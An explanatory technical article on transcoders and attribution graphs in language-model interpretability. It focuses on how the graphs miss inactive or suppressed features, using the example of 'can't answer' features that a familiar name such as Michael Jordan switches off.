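A transcoder has a similar structure, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Its activation function, JumpReLU, leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets all others to zero.

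During training, a penalty keeps most features off:

λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖Wi‖ · ai)

Here ai is the activation of feature i, ‖Wi‖ is the size of its output weights, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is close to a count of the active features. An average of 88 out of 10 million features were active for a token in an 18-layer model, and 235 out of 30 million in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both are less than 0.001%, compared with about 7% of the ReLU neurons in Nemotron-H.

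These zeros are exact, but they belong to the transcoder, not the language model. A larger λ would produce more of them without any change in the model. The transcoder is also imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's feed-forward layers with the largest transcoder trained for it, the most likely next token stayed the same for only 50% of their test prompts. So a feature can be inactive because the concept plays no part in the model's computation, or because the transcoder failed to detect it.

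### What an attribution graph contains

Ameisen and colleagues use these features to draw attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at one output token for one prompt. They add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the model's, so that the system reproduces the model's output exactly. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token receives from earlier ones. Each feature's pre-activation is then a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the system.

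The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the value:

A(s→t) = as · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source s, and w is the weight that connects s to the target on this prompt. If s is inactive, a_s is 0 and so are all its outgoing edges. An inactive feature therefore receives no credit, for the same reason as under LRP or gradient times activation.

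An inactive feature's incoming edges need not be zero, because they depend on the activations of earlier features. Adding the inactive feature to the graph can therefore show which earlier features kept it below its threshold. But the graph won't connect the feature to the output, so it explains why the feature is inactive without measuring how that affected the output.

The graph shows inhibition only when the target remains active. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football". If a feature switches another off completely, the graph leaves out both the inactive feature and the negative edge to it, so complete inhibition is easier to miss than partial inhibition.

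Ameisen and colleagues list their focus on active features among the main limitations of their method. They write that this is right only if no other features are involved in producing the answer, which can be false when one feature suppresses another. Someone who already suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but the graphs are supposed to reveal mechanisms that nobody has guessed in advance.

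### A refusal that a familiar name switches off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the clearest example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model apologized and said it could find no record of him. The graph for the beginning of this apology contains a group of "can't answer" features. These are switched on by features that are active in almost any conversation with a user, so refusing seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate them further.

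When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "Basketball", and its "can't answer" features are inactive or only weakly active. Lindsey and colleagues traced the inputs to these features and found that features for known answers and known entities inhibit them. A standard graph for "Basketball" would show how the model selected the sport, but it could leave out why the model answered instead of saying it couldn't.

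The researchers then tested this account by changing the features during processing. When they activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited these features for Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". These results support the claim that recognising a name suppresses the refusal.

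Activating the "unknown name" features, however, was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Many interventions also needed activations far higher than those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size under normal conditions.

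The same mechanism may explain why the model, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited them, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused. A large part of the explanation for the error is that the "can't answer" features were too weak.

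### Comparing two prompts

The comparison with Batkin shows which features could have been active for Jordan. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this leads to a measure of credit. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and a weight of 0.5 into the score for refusing:

| | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Input from conversation features | +6 | +6 |
| Input from "known answer" features | 0 | −7 |
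| Input from "known entity" features | 0 | −8 |
| Pre-activation | 6 | −9 |
| Activation | 6 | 0 |
| Contribution to the refusal score | 3 | 0 |

On the Jordan prompt alone, the feature contributes nothing. With the Batkin prompt as the reference, its credit is 0.5·(0 − 6) = −3, so its inactivity lowers the refusal score by 3. The credit again depends on the reference, but Batkin is a natural reference for explaining why the model answered one question and refused the other.

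Researchers can make this comparison experimentally by patching, a form of resampling that takes its values from the other prompt. If they copy the value 6 into the Jordan run, the refusal score rises by 3.

When they patch the inhibiting features instead, the result depends on the direction. Copying only the "known answer" features from Jordan to Batkin lowers the pre-activation from 6 to −1 and switches the refusal feature off. Copying their zero activations from Batkin to Jordan raises the pre-activation only from −9 to −2, so the refusal feature stays off, because the "known entity" features still inhibit it. A researcher who ran only the second experiment might wrongly conclude that the "known answer" features had no influence.

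Lindsey and colleagues also used features from one prompt to change the model's answer to a different prompt. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas are active. They found features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

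This shows that the California features would have mattered if they had been active. It doesn't follow that an explanation of "Austin" should mention that they were off, because one could say the same of the features for every other state. The "can't answer" features are better candidates for inclusion because they are active by default and something in the prompt suppresses them. The experiment gives no evidence that the California features would be active on the Dallas prompt without such suppression.

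An unreviewed post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a similar test on a smaller model. For "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the most likely next word was "golf", at 12.1%. Adding features from the Jordan prompt at twice their strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%. Since the model's most likely answer was already a sport, the test shows that features from one prompt can change the answer to another, but not that they suppress a refusal.

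### How many features a comparison leaves

Comparing activations on two prompts greatly reduces the number of features to consider. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies sparse autoencoders with a total of 425,984 features to Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. It compares an original prompt with an altered one and scores only the features whose activations differ, which leaves between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example, or 2.5% to 7.3% of the total. These counts include features that are active on both prompts at different strengths, so they are upper bounds on the number of features active on only one prompt.

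Which features are selected depends on the second prompt. If Batkin were replaced by a famous chess player, the "can't answer" features might be off both times and receive no credit. If the two prompts also differed in length or tone, many irrelevant features would appear in the comparison. A dead feature would not appear in any comparison. In a 2025 review of attribution graphs, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that badly chosen training settings can leave a transcoder with many dead features.

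The review also describes each graph as a record of how a model processed a single prompt, not as a general algorithm, and suggests merging graphs from several prompts. A merged graph could include features that are active on some prompts and inactive on others. This would extend the comparison to more than two prompts, although someone would still have to choose them.

### Searching without a second prompt

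Considering every inactive feature would take a lot of computation. For a prompt of 20 tokens, a transcoder with 30 million features has 600 million combinations of feature and token. If 235 features are active per token, only 4,700 of these combinations are active. Listing the inactive features is easy because the transcoder computes all the pre-activations anyway, but tracing their inputs and deciding which of them matter are hard. Even graphs of active features can be too large. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

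Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. If ht is the pre-activation of an inactive feature t, removing an active feature s changes it directly to:

ht − A(s→t)

Feature t is a candidate if this exceeds its threshold for some s. The rule would find a feature with a single strong inhibitor but miss the one in the table. Removing the "known answer" features raises that feature's pre-activation to −2, and removing the "known entity" features raises it to −1, so it becomes active only if both groups are removed. Testing pairs of nodes would find this feature, but 4,700 active nodes form about 11 million pairs. The rule could also select features that would become active but not affect the answer.

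One might hope to find inhibition in the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. With millions of features, however, many pairs have large weights between them by accident, although the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues filter these out by multiplying the weight V from feature i to feature j by how often and how strongly both are active:

V′ = V · E[ai·aj] / E[aj]

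E is the average over many texts. If feature i always switches feature j off, ai·aj is always 0, so V′ is also 0, however negative V is. The filter therefore treats perfect inhibition like an accidental connection. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it handles inhibition badly and that a search across all prompts has the same problem.

### Methods and measurements since 2025

Later work has mostly kept the restriction to active features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to a model that processes both images and text, but its graphs still leave out inactive features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features with similar roles after another program has computed the graph, so it doesn't change which features the graph contains.

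*DifFRACT* (2026) deals with inhibition more directly, in a text-to-image model. Its graphs include suppressors, which are active features whose negative edges inhibit a competing concept. Switching the image from one concept to another required changing both the features of the concept that was present and the features that suppressed the alternative. The paper distinguishes this active suppression from a feature merely being inactive. The "can't answer" features differ from the California ones in the same way.

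*Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model depends on inhibition. Its small language models combine several meanings of each word using weights that can be negative, so some meanings subtract from the result. Removing the subtraction after training raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.5 to 350 in a 70-million-parameter model and from 20.0 to 376 in a 350-million-parameter model. Yet a model trained without inhibition had a perplexity only about 1 point higher than one trained with it. The rest of the trained model had adapted to the subtraction, so the increase in perplexity from removing it greatly overstates how much the task requires inhibition. The experiment also tests subtracted values rather than inactive features.

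No one appears to have published a method that automatically finds suppressed features and adds them to attribution graphs, or to have measured how often such features matter to a model's answers. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they don't say how many of the failures were due to missing inactive features. One could estimate how often suppressed features matter by adding those found with prompt pairs to a large set of graphs, setting each to the value it has on the other prompt, and counting how often the answer changes. One could then compare this with how often the answer changes when active features are changed by similar amounts.
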